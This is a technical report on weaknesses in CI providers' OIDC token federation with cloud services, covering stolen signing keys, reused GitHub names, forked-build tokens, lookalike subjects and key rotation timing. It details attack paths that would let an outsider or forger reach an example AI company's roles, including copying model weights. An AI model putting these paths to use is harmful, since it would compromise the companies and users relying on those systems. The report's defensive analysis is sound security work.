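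The response would probably be harder to coordinate than Microsoft's. Microsoft ran both the issuer and the mail service, so it could reject the key, clear stored data from its own systems and search its logs for victims. Once it had invalidated the key, it knew that any further token signed with it was forged. GitHub controls only the issuer. AWS, Google, Microsoft and the package registries fetch GitHub's public keys separately and keep their own records, so each would have to look for victims among its own customers.

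The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers record every token they issue and check that record whenever someone presents a token. Google already did this where it could. But the Board noted that the method doesn't work when a separate company's service relies on the issuer, as AWS does with GitHub.

The Board also recommended replacing keys automatically, for example every month, and keeping them in isolated systems. It suggested separate keys for individual customers. If GitHub did this, someone who stole the example company's key could forge tokens only for that company. The Board also recommended tying tokens to a particular request or session, which stops a thief from reusing someone else's token but wouldn't stop a forger with the signing key, who could tie a new token to their own session.

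### Breaches of CI providers

In December 2022, an intruder got into some of the production systems of CircleCI, a CI provider. Malware on an engineer's laptop stole a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication. The intruder could use it to reach production because the engineer's job included creating access tokens for those systems. On 22 December the intruder copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the intruder also took encryption keys from a running process.

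CircleCI began investigating after a customer reported suspicious activity on 29 December 2022. On 4 January 2023 it warned all its customers to replace every secret stored with it. By the time it published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access to other systems as a result of the incident. The clean-up was a lot of work even without such access. The UK Ministry of Justice's *CircleCI Security Incident* (2023) records a repair time of 673 hours, or about four weeks.

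CircleCI advised customers to use OIDC tokens wherever possible, so that they would have fewer stored secrets that could be stolen. This is good advice for that kind of theft, but it makes the signing key more important. An intruder who can read encryption keys from a running process might also be able to read a signing key that the issuer keeps in memory. CircleCI's report doesn't mention the signing key, so it gives no evidence that this happened.

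A year later, on 26 December 2023, a security researcher reported a flaw that exposed credentials inside one of the production containers in which GitHub runs its software. GitHub fixed the flaw on its website the same day and was highly confident that nobody else had exploited it (GitHub, 2024). It then replaced all the credentials that might have been exposed, which disrupted its services between 27 and 29 December. Its announcement lists the keys that customers might have to update, including the one that signs code changes made on GitHub's website. The OIDC key isn't on the list, but GitHub replaced most of the credentials without any effect on customers, so the OIDC key may or may not have been among those replaced.

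A more serious breach followed in May 2026. A GitHub employee installed a malicious version of a code editor extension, and an intruder used the employee's device to copy GitHub's internal repositories. The intruder claimed to have about 3,800 of them, which GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) describes as broadly consistent with the company's findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) says they contained source code and internal configuration data. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* reported that a group called TeamPCP had claimed responsibility for the breach and was allegedly selling the repositories for $95,000.

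GitHub replaced its most important secrets within about two days. It later replaced a signing key for GitHub Enterprise Server, but that key proves that installation files come from GitHub and isn't used for ID tokens. GitHub found no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' own repositories, and promised a fuller report after the investigation. Its update doesn't mention the OIDC key.

The stolen code could still help someone plan a later attack on the issuer. The Cyber Safety Review Board says the group behind a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies looked for the source code of login systems and for where companies kept their keys. Google has linked that group to Storm-0558.

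None of these accounts reports the theft of a CI provider's OIDC signing key. This is limited reassurance, because a company may not know that someone has copied its key. Microsoft learned that its own signing key had been stolen only after a customer noticed the effects.

#### Attacks on customers and their jobs

Other attacks in 2026 went through GitHub's customers and didn't need the issuer's key. In November, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported that attackers had used 4,837 stolen accounts to propose code changes in 61,764 repositories, aiming to steal cloud credentials.

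In an attack on TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages, malware took a genuine ID token from the memory of a GitHub runner. Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2* describes how the malware exchanged the token for a Sigstore certificate and signed a malicious package. The signature was valid and identified the real TanStack workflow. But the token was only for one job, whereas someone with GitHub's signing key could have forged tokens for any project.

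The same campaign affected OpenAI. CyberInsider's *OpenAI confirms exposure in recent Shai Hulud supply chain attack* reported that the affected repositories had contained the keys OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI began replacing the keys, and Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June. These keys authenticate apps rather than build jobs, but the case gives AI developers a reason to check which of their own signing keys are in their repositories.

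The example company should expect attacks through accounts and jobs more often than attacks on an issuer's key, because it has more evidence of them. Key theft still deserves attention because it would expose so much at once.

### What a forger could do to the example company

If none of the example company's roles has a check outside the token, a forger who knows the role names and expected claims could use all 120. This table compares the forger with another GitHub customer who has only the tokens GitHub issues for their own jobs. Each row shows the effect of one condition on a role that also has the usual audience condition.

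| Condition on the role | Another GitHub customer | Forger with GitHub's key |
|---|---|---|
| Audience only | Gets in | Gets in |
| Any repository in `example-ai` | Kept out | Gets in with the organisation's name |
| Any branch of `model-deploy` | Kept out | Also needs the repository's name |
| Only the `main` branch of `model-deploy` | Kept out | Also needs the branch |
| Only the `prod` environment of `model-deploy` | Kept out | Needs the environment's name and avoids its approval rules |
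| Subject with ID numbers | Kept out | Also needs the organisation's and repository's numbers |
| Enterprise issuer address | Kept out | Gets in by writing that address, because the keys are the same |
| Requests from the company's network only | Kept out unless inside the network | Kept out unless inside the network |

The conditions on claims are still worth having, since they stop the much larger number of people who have a GitHub account but not GitHub's key. The last row differs because the forger can't satisfy the condition by changing the token. The company's own jobs would also have to send their requests through that network.

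The damage depends on what each relying party allows:

| What the forger could use | Possible damage | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 roles that can read weight storage | Copying the model's weights | Permission to read only the files that the job needs, network conditions and organisation-wide denials |
| 15 roles that can change production | Changing or shutting down live systems | The same kinds of limit, applied to changes |
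| The remaining AWS roles | Whatever each role permits | Each role's permissions |
| PyPI and npm packages | Releasing malicious versions of the company's libraries | Any approval that the registry requires outside the token |
| Sigstore | Signing a malicious image in the name of the company's workflow | The forger also needs a way to put the image on a server, and the signature appears in a public log |
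| OpenAI's API | Using models at the company's expense | The service account's permissions and spending limits |

The weight roles come first because the company can't take back a stolen copy of the weights. It can rebuild a server or withdraw a bad release, though customers may already have installed the release.

If the company added a network condition to only those three roles, a forger outside the network could still use the other 117. One of the production roles might be able to change the software on a server that loads the weights, and that server is already inside the network. The forger could then obtain the weights without using any of the three roles. The company therefore needs to trace what each of the 15 production roles can change, and treat any that control such a server as if they could read the weights themselves.

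## When a validly signed token says something false

An outsider could also get into the example company's roles without GitHub's key if GitHub signed a token with the wrong contents. In this kind of failure, called a claim-generation fault, the key is safe and the signature is valid, but the claims are false or fit more than one job. AWS can't detect the fault because the token passes the same checks as any other.

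There are four main kinds:

- **A name passes to a new owner.** The new owner's jobs then get the subjects that the old owner's jobs used to have.
- **A job gets another job's identity.** An outsider proposes a change to `model-deploy`, and the CI provider runs the outsider's code with a token that names `model-deploy`.
- **Two subjects look alike.** The issuer joins several values into one string, and two different jobs end up with the same text.
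- **A bootstrap credential works after its job has ended.** Someone who copied it from the runner can keep getting tokens for a job that is no longer running.

When a name is reused, every claim in the token can be true, since the job did run in a repository called `example-ai/model-deploy`, but the trust policy doesn't record which owner the company meant to trust. A policy with no subject condition is a separate problem, because the error is in the policy even though the token is accurate.

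### Names that pass to a new owner

When a GitHub user or organisation changes its name, anyone can claim the old name after a waiting period. GitHub doesn't notify the cloud provider, so a role that trusted the old name still trusts it. *Mutable subjects in federated identity credentials* (Microsoft, 2026) calls this subject recycling and warns that the most exposed rules are those left behind after a project has closed.

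An outsider can reuse a deleted repository's full name only if the owner's name is free. If the example company deletes a repository but keeps its organisation, only people who can create repositories in `example-ai` can reuse the name. That could still matter in a company with 900 repositories, because an employee with no access to the weights might be allowed to create a repository with that name.

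#### How many roles trust an abandoned name

The main evidence comes from *Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026), a study by the head of research at Astrix Security. Astrix, now part of Cisco, sells a product that finds abandoned cloud identities, so it benefits if the problem looks large. One part of the study used customers' data, and the other used public code.

Astrix took every AWS and Azure identity in the customer data that trusted GitHub's issuer, read the owner's name from its subject condition, and checked whether anyone on GitHub still held that name. It found that 14% of the names in AWS and 24% in Azure were unregistered. On average, more than 12 cloud identities trusted a repository under each deleted name, although the abstract of the fwd:cloudsec talk *Sub:jugation* (2026) gives the average as 10 to 12.

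These are percentages of names, not roles. Among identities of all ages, Skverer found that about 8% trusted an abandoned name. The study doesn't give the number of names or customers, and a security company's customers aren't a random sample. Some of the unregistered names may be spelling mistakes that never belonged to anyone, though an outsider could register these just as easily.

At the average rate of 8%, the example company would have nine or ten such roles among its 120. But most of its policies probably name the same organisation, so it could have no exposed roles, or dozens if it once changed its name.

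In the second part, Astrix tested what an outsider could learn without access to anyone's cloud account. Over six months, it searched public code on GitHub and found about 28,000 workflows that requested ID tokens. It verified that about 10,000 of them used the tokens to reach AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. About 13% of those had the cloud identity in clear text, although the usual advice is to keep it in a variable that outsiders can't read.

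| Cloud | Workflows verified | Cloud identity in clear text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 3,710 | 814 | 22% |
| Azure | 4,794 | 45 | 1% |
| Google Cloud | 1,789 | 514 | 29% |

Azure had the larger share of abandoned names in the customer data but hardly any exposed identities in public code. An outsider who relied on this search would therefore find far more identities to try on AWS.

Skverer estimates that eight cloud identities become open to takeover every month from public information alone. Astrix saw about 60 of the names in its collection disappear each month, and 13% of 60 is about eight. The estimate assumes that workflows under deleted names expose their cloud identities as often as other workflows do, and that the roles still exist. Skverer also equates 300 new workflows a day with about a million a year, but the correct figure is about 110,000.

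The study shows exposure to the takeover, which Skverer demonstrates on an invented company, but doesn't report an attacker using it on a real one. The check is still worth doing for the example company because it takes little work. It involves listing every owner's name in the 120 trust policies and confirming that the company still controls each one on GitHub.

### GitHub's immutable subjects

Skverer reported the problem to GitHub on 16 February 2025. GitHub confirmed it on 6 March, paid a bounty in February 2026 and announced a fix on 23 April, just over 14 months after the report.

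The fix is the subject format with ID numbers, which GitHub calls an immutable subject. GitHub assigns each number once, so someone who registers an old name gets a different number.

GitHub first planned to make the new format automatic on 18 June 2026. It withdrew the first version because two organisations could end up with the same subject, and released a corrected version by 28 May. It later postponed the automatic change until 15 July.

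#### Whether an old policy still matches

Suppose the example company used to be called `example-labs` on GitHub, and one of its roles still trusts that name. Someone else registers the name and creates a repository called `model-deploy`. If they do so after 15 July 2026, the subject looks like this:

```text
repo:example-labs@987654/model-deploy@654321:ref:refs/heads/main
```

The old policy requires a `/` right after `example-labs`, but the new subject has an `@` there, so AWS refuses the token. A wildcard at the end of the policy doesn't change this, but a wildcard right after the name makes the subject match, because `*` also matches `@` and `/`.

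| Subject condition in the policy | Repository created after 15 July 2026 | Repository created under the reused name before then, still in the old format |
|---|---|---|
| `repo:example-labs/model-deploy:ref:refs/heads/main` | Refused | Accepted |
| `repo:example-labs/model-deploy:*` | Refused | Accepted |
| `repo:example-labs/*` | Refused | Accepted |
| `repo:example-labs*` | Accepted | Accepted |
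| `repo:example-labs@*/model-deploy@*:ref:refs/heads/main` | Accepted | Refused |
| `repo:example-labs@123456/model-deploy@456789:ref:refs/heads/main` | Refused | Refused |

Abandoned GitHub names still need work after GitHub's fix, contrary to Skverer's advice. As the right-hand column shows, someone who took over a name before the change can still match an old policy exactly. GitHub's announcement also covers renamed repositories but doesn't mention renamed organisations, so it is unclear whether an old repository switches format when its owner is renamed. The company should delete any role that trusts a name it has given up.

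The wildcards are a trap for careful companies too. An administrator who wants one policy to accept both formats might write `repo:example-ai*/model-deploy*`. This accepts any owner ID, and it also matches a different organisation whose name begins with `example-ai`. Listing both subjects in full is safer:

```json
"token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": [
  "repo:example-ai/model-deploy:ref:refs/heads/main",
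  "repo:example-ai@123456/model-deploy@456789:ref:refs/heads/main"
]
```

With `StringEquals`, AWS accepts a token that matches either line. Once the repository has switched and a deployment has worked, the administrator deletes the first line. Microsoft's *Migrate GitHub Actions federated credentials to immutable subjects* (2026) gives the same order for Azure: add the new rule beside the old one, opt the repository in, test it, then remove the old rule. If the administrator forgets the last step, the weakness that the migration was meant to fix remains.

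GitHub lets a company opt in one repository at a time or a whole organisation at once. At the example company, switching the whole organisation would change the subjects of all its older repositories, and deployments would fail wherever nobody had updated the policy. Starting with the repositories behind the three weight roles limits the disruption and protects the most valuable access first.

#### Rules that match a different claim

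Immutable subjects protect only the rules that check the subject. GitHub's tokens also have separate `repository` and `repository_owner` claims, which still contain only names. A rule in Google Cloud or Vault that checks one of those claims but not the subject would still accept a new owner's token.

The corresponding ID claims are `repository_id` and `repository_owner_id`. AWS has been able to check `repository_id` since it added support for selected GitHub claims, so a company can tie a role to one repository without changing the token's subject format. Few public repositories seem to have used this. In August 2026, Microsoft advised Azure administrators to consider checking both ID claims as well as the subject, using a feature still in preview.

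PyPI has avoided the problem from the start. According to BoostSecurity Labs, it ignores the subject and checks the owner's ID number when deciding who may publish. npm, RubyGems and crates.io (the Rust registry) ask maintainers to type in names. It is unclear from their public instructions whether they convert these names to ID numbers internally.

### What GitLab and HashiCorp have changed

Skverer reported the same weakness to GitLab on 31 March 2026. On 6 April the outside service that sorts GitLab's security reports closed the ticket, calling the attack purely theoretical. GitLab reopened it on 18 May and released a first fix on 1 June.

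GitLab now refuses to issue an ID token if the subject contains a project path that once belonged to a different project. This is stronger than GitHub's fix in one respect, because a loose wildcard can't match a token that GitLab never issues, and companies don't have to edit their old policies to benefit.

The new owner of the path can still get tokens by starting the subject with the project's ID number instead of the path. A policy that expects the old path in the subject will refuse those tokens. But GitLab's *OpenID Connect (OIDC) Authentication Using ID Tokens* lists `project_path` as a separate claim in every token, so a relying party that checks only `project_path` needs to check `project_id` too.

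How easily a company can add an ID check depends on the relying party. For GitLab.com, AWS can check `project_id` and `namespace_id`, the number of the group or user that holds the project. For a self-managed GitLab server, the subject is the only one of GitLab's identifying claims that AWS can check. On Azure, a GitLab rule that uses wildcards must match the subject and at least one of the project, namespace and user IDs, according to Microsoft's *Workload Identities Federated Credential Mutable Subjects* (2026).

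HashiCorp is further behind. Its hosted service, HCP Terraform, changes cloud systems based on written descriptions. HashiCorp received Skverer's report on 10 May 2026 and by 1 June had added a warning for customers who change their organisation's name. Skverer expected a permanent fix but had no date for it.

There is no sign of that fix yet. HashiCorp's *Changelog* (2026) lists changes to HCP Terraform up to 12 November without mentioning a new subject format. HashiCorp's *Workload identity* still describes a subject made from the organisation, project and workspace names, and notes that customers can change all three. The ID numbers are in separate claims.

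A company that changes its HCP Terraform organisation name should therefore keep the old name registered, or remove every role that trusts that name before releasing it. Checking `terraform_organization_id` also works where the relying party supports it, but AWS didn't include HCP Terraform when it announced support for extra claims in February 2026.

CircleCI's default subject doesn't have this weakness because it consists of the organisation, project and user IDs. *Trust Conditions for OIDC Identity Provider*, a guide from another CI service, Buddy, shows this format and also lists a separate claim, `vcs-origin`, that contains the repository's web address. A rule based on that claim alone would again depend on names.

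### Subjects that look alike

GitHub's first version of the immutable subject joined each name to its ID number with a hyphen. Names on GitHub can also contain hyphens, so AWS would receive the same text, `repo:example-ai-123456/`, for both the organisation `example-ai` with the ID 123456 and an organisation named `example-ai-123456` whose repositories still used the old format.

BoostSecurity Labs noticed this on the day of the announcement and confirmed it using two of its own organisations. GitHub's settings page for one organisation displayed a subject prefix that the other could already produce, with a recommendation to copy it into cloud trust policies. Someone else had registered an organisation called `aws-2232217` 19 minutes before BoostSecurity's researcher thought of the idea, apparently also to test it.

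In one way, the flaw was more serious than the problem GitHub was trying to fix. An attacker can reuse a name only after its owner has given it up, but the hyphen let an outsider prepare a lookalike of any active organisation and wait for it to opt in. GitHub removed the announcement within hours but left the feature on overnight, turning it off on 24 April, about an hour after BoostSecurity's report. BoostSecurity knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

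The corrected version uses `@`, which GitHub doesn't allow in the names of users, organisations or repositories, so nobody can register a name that imitates the new format.

#### Templates that customers write

GitHub also lets customers choose which claims go into the subject and in what order. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, warns that this can weaken a policy, because people can choose some of the values themselves, such as a workflow's name. If a company's subject contained only that name, any GitHub customer could give a workflow the same name and produce the same subject.

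The order of the parts in a token's subject can also matter. Unit 42 describes a subject that puts the workflow's name before the repository. An outsider could give their own workflow a name that contains the text of both parts, then set their subject to include only the workflow name. Their subject would then look like the company's full subject.

GitHub replaces any colon inside a value with `%3A`, which should stop this imitation because the outsider's colons would no longer match the real separators. This escaping doesn't help if the subject contains only values that outsiders can choose. It also doesn't prevent name reuse in a template such as `repository_owner:example-ai`, which follows one of GitHub's examples.

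For repositories that use immutable subjects, GitHub always puts the ID numbers in the part of the subject that names the repository, even in a custom template. GitHub's reference doesn't cover templates that leave that part out. A company with custom subjects should check a real token from one of its own jobs before relying on the new format.

A badly designed template can also make jobs within one company indistinguishable. Spacelift, a service for managing cloud systems, used to build its subject from the short name of a space, its term for a group of related projects. The spaces `/root/production/us-east-1` and `/root/staging/us-east-1` therefore had the same subject, so a cloud policy couldn't separate production from testing. Since February 2026, Spacelift has let customers write their own template (Spacelift, 2026). The fault doesn't directly help an outsider, but it could let a weakly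 protected test job use a production role.

### Jobs that get another project's identity

Open-source projects often accept changes from strangers. A stranger copies the repository (the copy is called a fork), edits it, and opens a pull request asking the owners to merge the edits. The CI provider usually tests the edited code before anyone accepts it, so it has to run a stranger's code in a job that belongs to the owners' project.

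Unit 42 found that CircleCI gave jobs for pull requests from forks an ID token with the identity of the original project. A stranger could therefore fork a public repository that used CircleCI, send a pull request, and receive a token that the project's cloud roles accepted. The token had a valid signature and described the project correctly, but the job that received it was running the stranger's code.

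Since 13 June 2023, CircleCI has withheld ID tokens from forked builds unless the customer turns on a setting called "Pass Secrets to Forked Builds". CircleCI told Unit 42 that no customer had identified a vulnerability, and that its earlier default had given every authorised job a token and left customers to restrict access. That description of the default is fair, but a project owner had little reason to expect that a stranger's pull request would count as an authorised job.

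The extent of the flaw is less clear. The summary of *OH-MY-DC* (Hahami, 2024), the conference talk that first disclosed it, refers to access to "any of their customers' cloud environments". Unit 42's later article describes a narrower route that starts from a public repository and needs a cloud role that trusts that repository's tokens. Strangers could not have used this route against a company with only private repositories.

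GitLab had a similar fault, which a researcher with the username skybound (2025) reported on 9 May 2025 in *CI ID Token Manipulated claims vulnerability for forked projects MR pipelines*. The researcher tested it with a second account that could contribute to a project but couldn't change its protected `main` branch. When that account proposed a change from its own fork, GitLab gave the resulting job a token with the same subject as a job on the project's real `main` branch.

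Other claims in the token showed the difference. `ref_protected` was `false`, but it was `true` for a real job on `main`, and `pipeline_source` showed that the job came from a proposed change. A relying party that checked either claim could have refused the token. AWS couldn't check these claims then, but it now can for GitLab.com.

GitLab planned to take the project details in these tokens from the fork, and its current reference describes the project claims that way. An extra condition on `ref_protected` is still useful, because it would have stopped this attack before GitLab knew about the fault.

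On GitHub, a job that starts from a pull request gets a token whose subject ends in `pull_request`, so a policy that accepts only `main` rejects it. If the job names an environment such as `prod`, the subject includes neither this marker nor the branch, so the environment's own rules have to keep unapproved code out.

### Credentials that outlive the job

An issuer has to check that a job is still running each time the job's bootstrap credential is used to request a token. If it checks only that the credential is genuine, someone who copied it could get new tokens long after the job had finished. Those tokens would identify a real job but falsely imply that it was still running.

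Neither Skverer nor Unit 42 reports a case of this, so it is only a possible flaw. A customer can ask the CI provider when the credential stops working and whether cancelling a job disables it immediately.

ID tokens can also outlast their jobs, even when the issuer works as intended. GitLab sets a token's lifetime to the job's timeout, the longest time the job may run, or to five minutes if the job doesn't specify a timeout. If a deployment with a three-hour timeout finishes in four minutes, its token remains valid for almost three more hours. HCP Terraform also ties the token's lifetime to a timeout. Shorter timeouts on deployment jobs reduce this risk without changing the cloud roles.

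### A missing check at Microsoft

The relying party can also make the mistake. In July 2025, Mollema found a flaw of this kind in Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing who can log in to an organisation's systems (*One Token to rule them all*, 2025). Each organisation has its own area, called a tenant, and the flaw, CVE-2025-55241, could have given an attacker full control of almost every tenant in the world.

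Microsoft's own services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for users when communicating with one another. Microsoft's older Azure AD Graph API accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from, so a token from one organisation's tenant could work in another's. As in the Storm-0558 case, a service accepted a valid signature without checking whose accounts the token should be able to access.

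Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it three days later, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability*. Microsoft again ran both the issuer and the relying party, and customers didn't have to do anything. GitHub's fix for reused names, by contrast, still depends on customers changing their policies.

*Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants* (Harris, 2025) reported no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. This is weak reassurance because, according to SecurityWeek, an attacker could have used it without leaving a trace.

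### Claim faults compared with key theft

Most claim faults affect fewer customers than a stolen key but take much less effort to exploit. They also leave better evidence. When an outsider gains access through a reused name, GitHub has a record of a real job and the account that ran it, so investigators can trace the access.

The company also has more control over claim faults. It can delete old roles and add conditions on ID numbers, and only a forger with the signing key could get around those conditions.

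| Fault | Reach | Skill and access needed | Trace left | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name with a new owner | Customers whose rules trust a name they gave up | Little skill: an account under the old name, and the cloud role's name | A real job in the issuer's records, and the expected subject in the cloud's log | The issuer, with ID numbers or a block on reused names; customers, by deleting old roles and checking IDs |
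| Job with another project's identity | Projects that run proposed changes from outsiders | Little skill: permission to propose a change, and the cloud role's name | The proposed change and its job in the CI provider's records | The CI provider; customers, by withholding tokens from these jobs |
| Subjects that look alike | Customers who use the faulty format or template | Moderate skill: an understanding of how the issuer builds subjects | A real job in the issuer's records, under a different owner or project | The issuer; customers, for templates they write |
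| Bootstrap credential that works too long | The project whose credential leaked | Moderate skill: a way to copy the credential from a job | A token request after the job ended, if the issuer logs requests | The issuer |
| Missing tenant check in Entra ID | Almost every Entra ID tenant | High skill: knowledge of undocumented tokens | Possibly none | Microsoft |
| Stolen signing key | Every customer of a shared issuer | High skill or inside access: a copy of the key | No job at the issuer, and a false subject in the cloud's log | The issuer, by replacing the key, and relying parties, by rejecting the old one |

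## Replacing and withdrawing signing keys

Relying parties cache an issuer's JWKS and use that copy until it is due for renewal, rather than downloading the JWKS every time a job presents a token. An issuer that plans to replace its signing key can wait for relying parties to renew their copies. If the key is stolen, the issuer must withdraw it immediately, but relying parties will keep accepting tokens signed with it until they renew their copies.

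### A planned rotation

Replacing a key on schedule limits how long a stolen copy is useful. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys after the manual process caused an outage, which is why Storm-0558 could still use a key from 2016. Duende Software's *Why Signing Key Rotation Matters in OpenID Connect and Duende IdentityServer* (2026) adds that scheduled replacement lets an issuer adopt newer algorithms and keeps staff ready for an emergency.

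Allam and Arderne give the steps and timings that Trigger.dev uses:

1. Publish the new key in the JWKS beside the old one, but keep signing with the old one.
2. Wait about 6.5 minutes for relying parties to fetch the new list.
3. Start signing with the new key.
4. Keep the old key in the list for just over a day, so that the tokens it signed can expire.
5. Remove the old key.

The wait in step 2 is the sum of the times an old key list can stay cached, plus a safety margin. Trigger.dev sends its JWKS with a `Cache-Control` header whose `max-age` value lets recipients keep a copy for up to five minutes. Its own servers may hold an old copy for another 30 seconds, and the company adds a 60-second margin. The total covers only relying parties that follow the header, since others refresh their copies on their own schedule.

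#### Tokens with an unfamiliar key ID

Many relying parties also fetch the list again when a token's header has a key ID that isn't in their copy. They need to limit how often they do this, because otherwise anyone could make them flood the issuer with requests by sending tokens with invented key IDs. *Caching JWKS signing key*, a thread on the support forum of the login service Auth0, suggests waiting at least five minutes between attempts.

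Caching limits vary widely. `jose`, a popular JavaScript library for checking tokens, keeps keys for up to 10 minutes but can fetch them again after 30 seconds if a token has an unknown key ID. The software described in Authrim's *JWKS Management* waits an hour by default before fetching keys again, even if it can't find the key it needs.

#### What breaks when an issuer skips a step

If the issuer starts signing with a new key as soon as it publishes it, relying parties with an old key list reject genuine tokens. With `jose`, the failures should last 30 seconds at most, and a job that retries might still succeed. With Authrim's default setting, deployments could fail for up to an hour. VerifyJWT, a Google tool that checks tokens for web services, has a similar weakness. According to a forum answer in *VerifyJWT JWKS Uri Caching*, its cache works only if issuers add new keys before using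 them, and signing with a key within five minutes of publishing it can cause errors.

If the issuer removes the old key too soon, unexpired tokens signed with it stop working. GitHub's example token lasts five minutes, so keeping the old key for a short time would be enough for tokens like it. GitLab's tokens can last as long as a job's timeout, so GitLab would have to keep an old key for the longest timeout it allows.

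If an issuer never removes the old key, nothing fails, so nobody has a reason to complain. But anyone who stole that key can keep using it, so the rotation has achieved very little.

### Finding out how often an issuer changes its keys

In *JWT signing keys should be rotated*, an entry in GitLab's public list of known problems, the company's own staff point out that GitLab.com's token keys were the same as on 22 October 2022 and describe them as "never rotated". They ask for frequent, automatic rotation.

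Other issuers rotate their keys routinely. *Key rotation*, from the login service Okta, describes automatic replacement, with emergency replacement when needed. Okta also shortens the cache time it gives relying parties as the current rotation period runs out, so that they pick up changes promptly. Google uses the keys it manages for service accounts to sign for at most two weeks, according to documentation quoted in a reply to wilsonWu in *Oauth 2.0 JWK rotate period*. These aren't a CI provider's keys, but they show that a very large service can change keys this often.

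A customer can check any issuer's practice by saving its JWKS every day. This is better evidence than a published schedule, because it shows what the issuer actually did. The commands below save GitHub's list and print a line for each key:

```sh
issuer=https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com
jwks_url=$(curl -s "$issuer/.well-known/openid-configuration" | jq -r .jwks_uri)
curl -s "$jwks_url" > "jwks-$(date +%F).json"
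jq -r '.keys[] | [.kid, .kty, (.n // "" | length)] | @tsv' "jwks-$(date +%F).json"
```

The first column is the key ID and the second is the key type. The third is the length, in characters, of the large number inside an RSA public key. A length of 342 means a 2,048-bit key, and 512 means a 3,072-bit key. The same commands work for GitLab.com and a CircleCI organisation's address if you change the first line.

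The list shows which keys relying parties will accept, but not which one the issuer is using. The company can find that out by recording the `kid` in the header of a token from one of its own jobs. If a new key appears in the list and the tokens later switch to it, but the old key is still listed months later, the issuer has skipped step 5. On CircleCI Server, the customer has to arrange the rotation.

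### Measuring a relying party's cache

How soon a key change takes effect depends on the relying parties as well as the issuer's schedule. AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and HashiCorp Vault each decide how long to trust a cached copy of an issuer's key list. The example company needs that figure for every relying party in its inventory, and can either ask each relying party's provider or measure the cache time with a small test issuer of its own.

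The test needs a separate cloud account and a role with no permissions. The company registers the test issuer there and exchanges one token, which makes the cloud fetch the key list. The company then removes the signing key from the list and keeps presenting new tokens signed with it until the cloud refuses them. The time between removal and refusal is the cache lifetime.

The test issuer should send the same `Cache-Control` header as GitHub, since some relying parties follow it. A large cloud may also have many servers that each keep their own copy of the key list, so one quick refusal could come from a server that had just renewed its copy. It is safer to repeat the test and plan around the longest result.

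### Withdrawing a stolen key

In an emergency, the issuer wants the old key to stop working at once. Fetching the key list again for unknown key IDs doesn't help, because a token forged with the old key has a key ID that the relying party already knows. The relying party can therefore pick up a new key in seconds but still accept a withdrawn one until its cached copy of the list expires.

Genuine tokens may speed up the removal of a stolen key from a relying party's copy of the issuer's key list. When the issuer switches to a new key, the next real job presents an unfamiliar key ID, and the relying party may respond by replacing its whole list, which drops the stolen key. This depends on the relying party's software and on a real job arriving soon. If the relying party keeps a separate copy of the list for each customer, a role that a customer uses once a week gets little benefit.

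Access doesn't end when the copy expires either. Suppose GitHub withdraws a stolen key at 12:00, and a relying party that keeps keys for 10 minutes fetched its list just before then. A forger can still exchange a token at 12:09. If the resulting cloud credentials last an hour, the forger has access until 13:09. The longest possible exposure after withdrawal is therefore:

**exposure = cache lifetime + lifetime of the credentials**

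| Cache lifetime | Credential lifetime | Longest exposure after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour | 70 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 12 hours | 12 hours 10 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 25 hours |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 36 hours |

The cache figures are examples, not measurements of AWS. `jose` keeps keys for ten minutes, and Authrim's software allows at most 24 hours. The credential figures are AWS's default and maximum.

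The formula omits the token's lifetime because a forged token stops working when the relying party drops the key, whatever its expiry time. The formula also starts at the withdrawal, so the time before anyone notices the theft must be added. It leaves out any lasting access the forger creates in the meantime, such as a new user account.

The example company can't shorten AWS's cache, but it can limit how long credentials last. Lowering a role's maximum session from 12 hours to one, the lowest AWS allows, shortens the longest possible exposure by 11 hours. Configuring jobs to request shorter sessions doesn't help, because a forger would request the full hour. The company may also be able to end active sessions early.

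This is worth doing for all 18 sensitive roles, though it wouldn't stop the weights from being copied. Copying a terabyte at 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, so even the shortest exposure in the table is long enough. Weight storage needs limits that apply while the forger still has valid credentials.

#### Outages and spare keys

Taking an issuer's systems offline during an emergency can prolong the exposure. In *JWKS Caching Strategy Recommendations*, FrostbyteApps asked about the caching instructions on an Auth0 key list. Recipients were supposed to renew their copy after 15 seconds, but `stale-if-error=86400` allowed them to keep using an old copy for 24 hours if the server returned an error. If such a list went offline just after a theft, some relying parties could keep accepting the stolen key for a day. The issuer should keep the address running and serve a list without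 that key.

Removing the key also disrupts honest customers, because tokens already signed with it stop working and some relying parties don't yet have its replacement. An issuer can avoid the second problem by always publishing its next public key in advance, as Auth0 does before a planned rotation, so that relying parties already have it when it's needed. The matching private key has to be stored where the intruder couldn't reach it, or both private keys may be stolen together.

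#### Two emergency replacements at GitHub

In March 2023, GitHub discovered that the private half of one of its SSH host keys had briefly been visible in a public repository. Developers often use SSH, a method of connecting to another computer, to copy code to and from GitHub. The host key lets their computers confirm that they have reached GitHub and not an impostor.

GitHub replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March, within days of finding the exposure. Computers that had stored the old RSA key then displayed a warning that someone might be intercepting the connection, and refused to connect until their owners removed that key. Some automated jobs also failed. Customers who used GitHub's other types of host key were not affected.

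Replacing an OIDC key should take less work than replacing the exposed SSH key did, because relying parties can fetch the new key from the issuer. SSH users had stored their own copies of the key, so many had to replace it by hand, and their computers still trusted the exposed key until they did.

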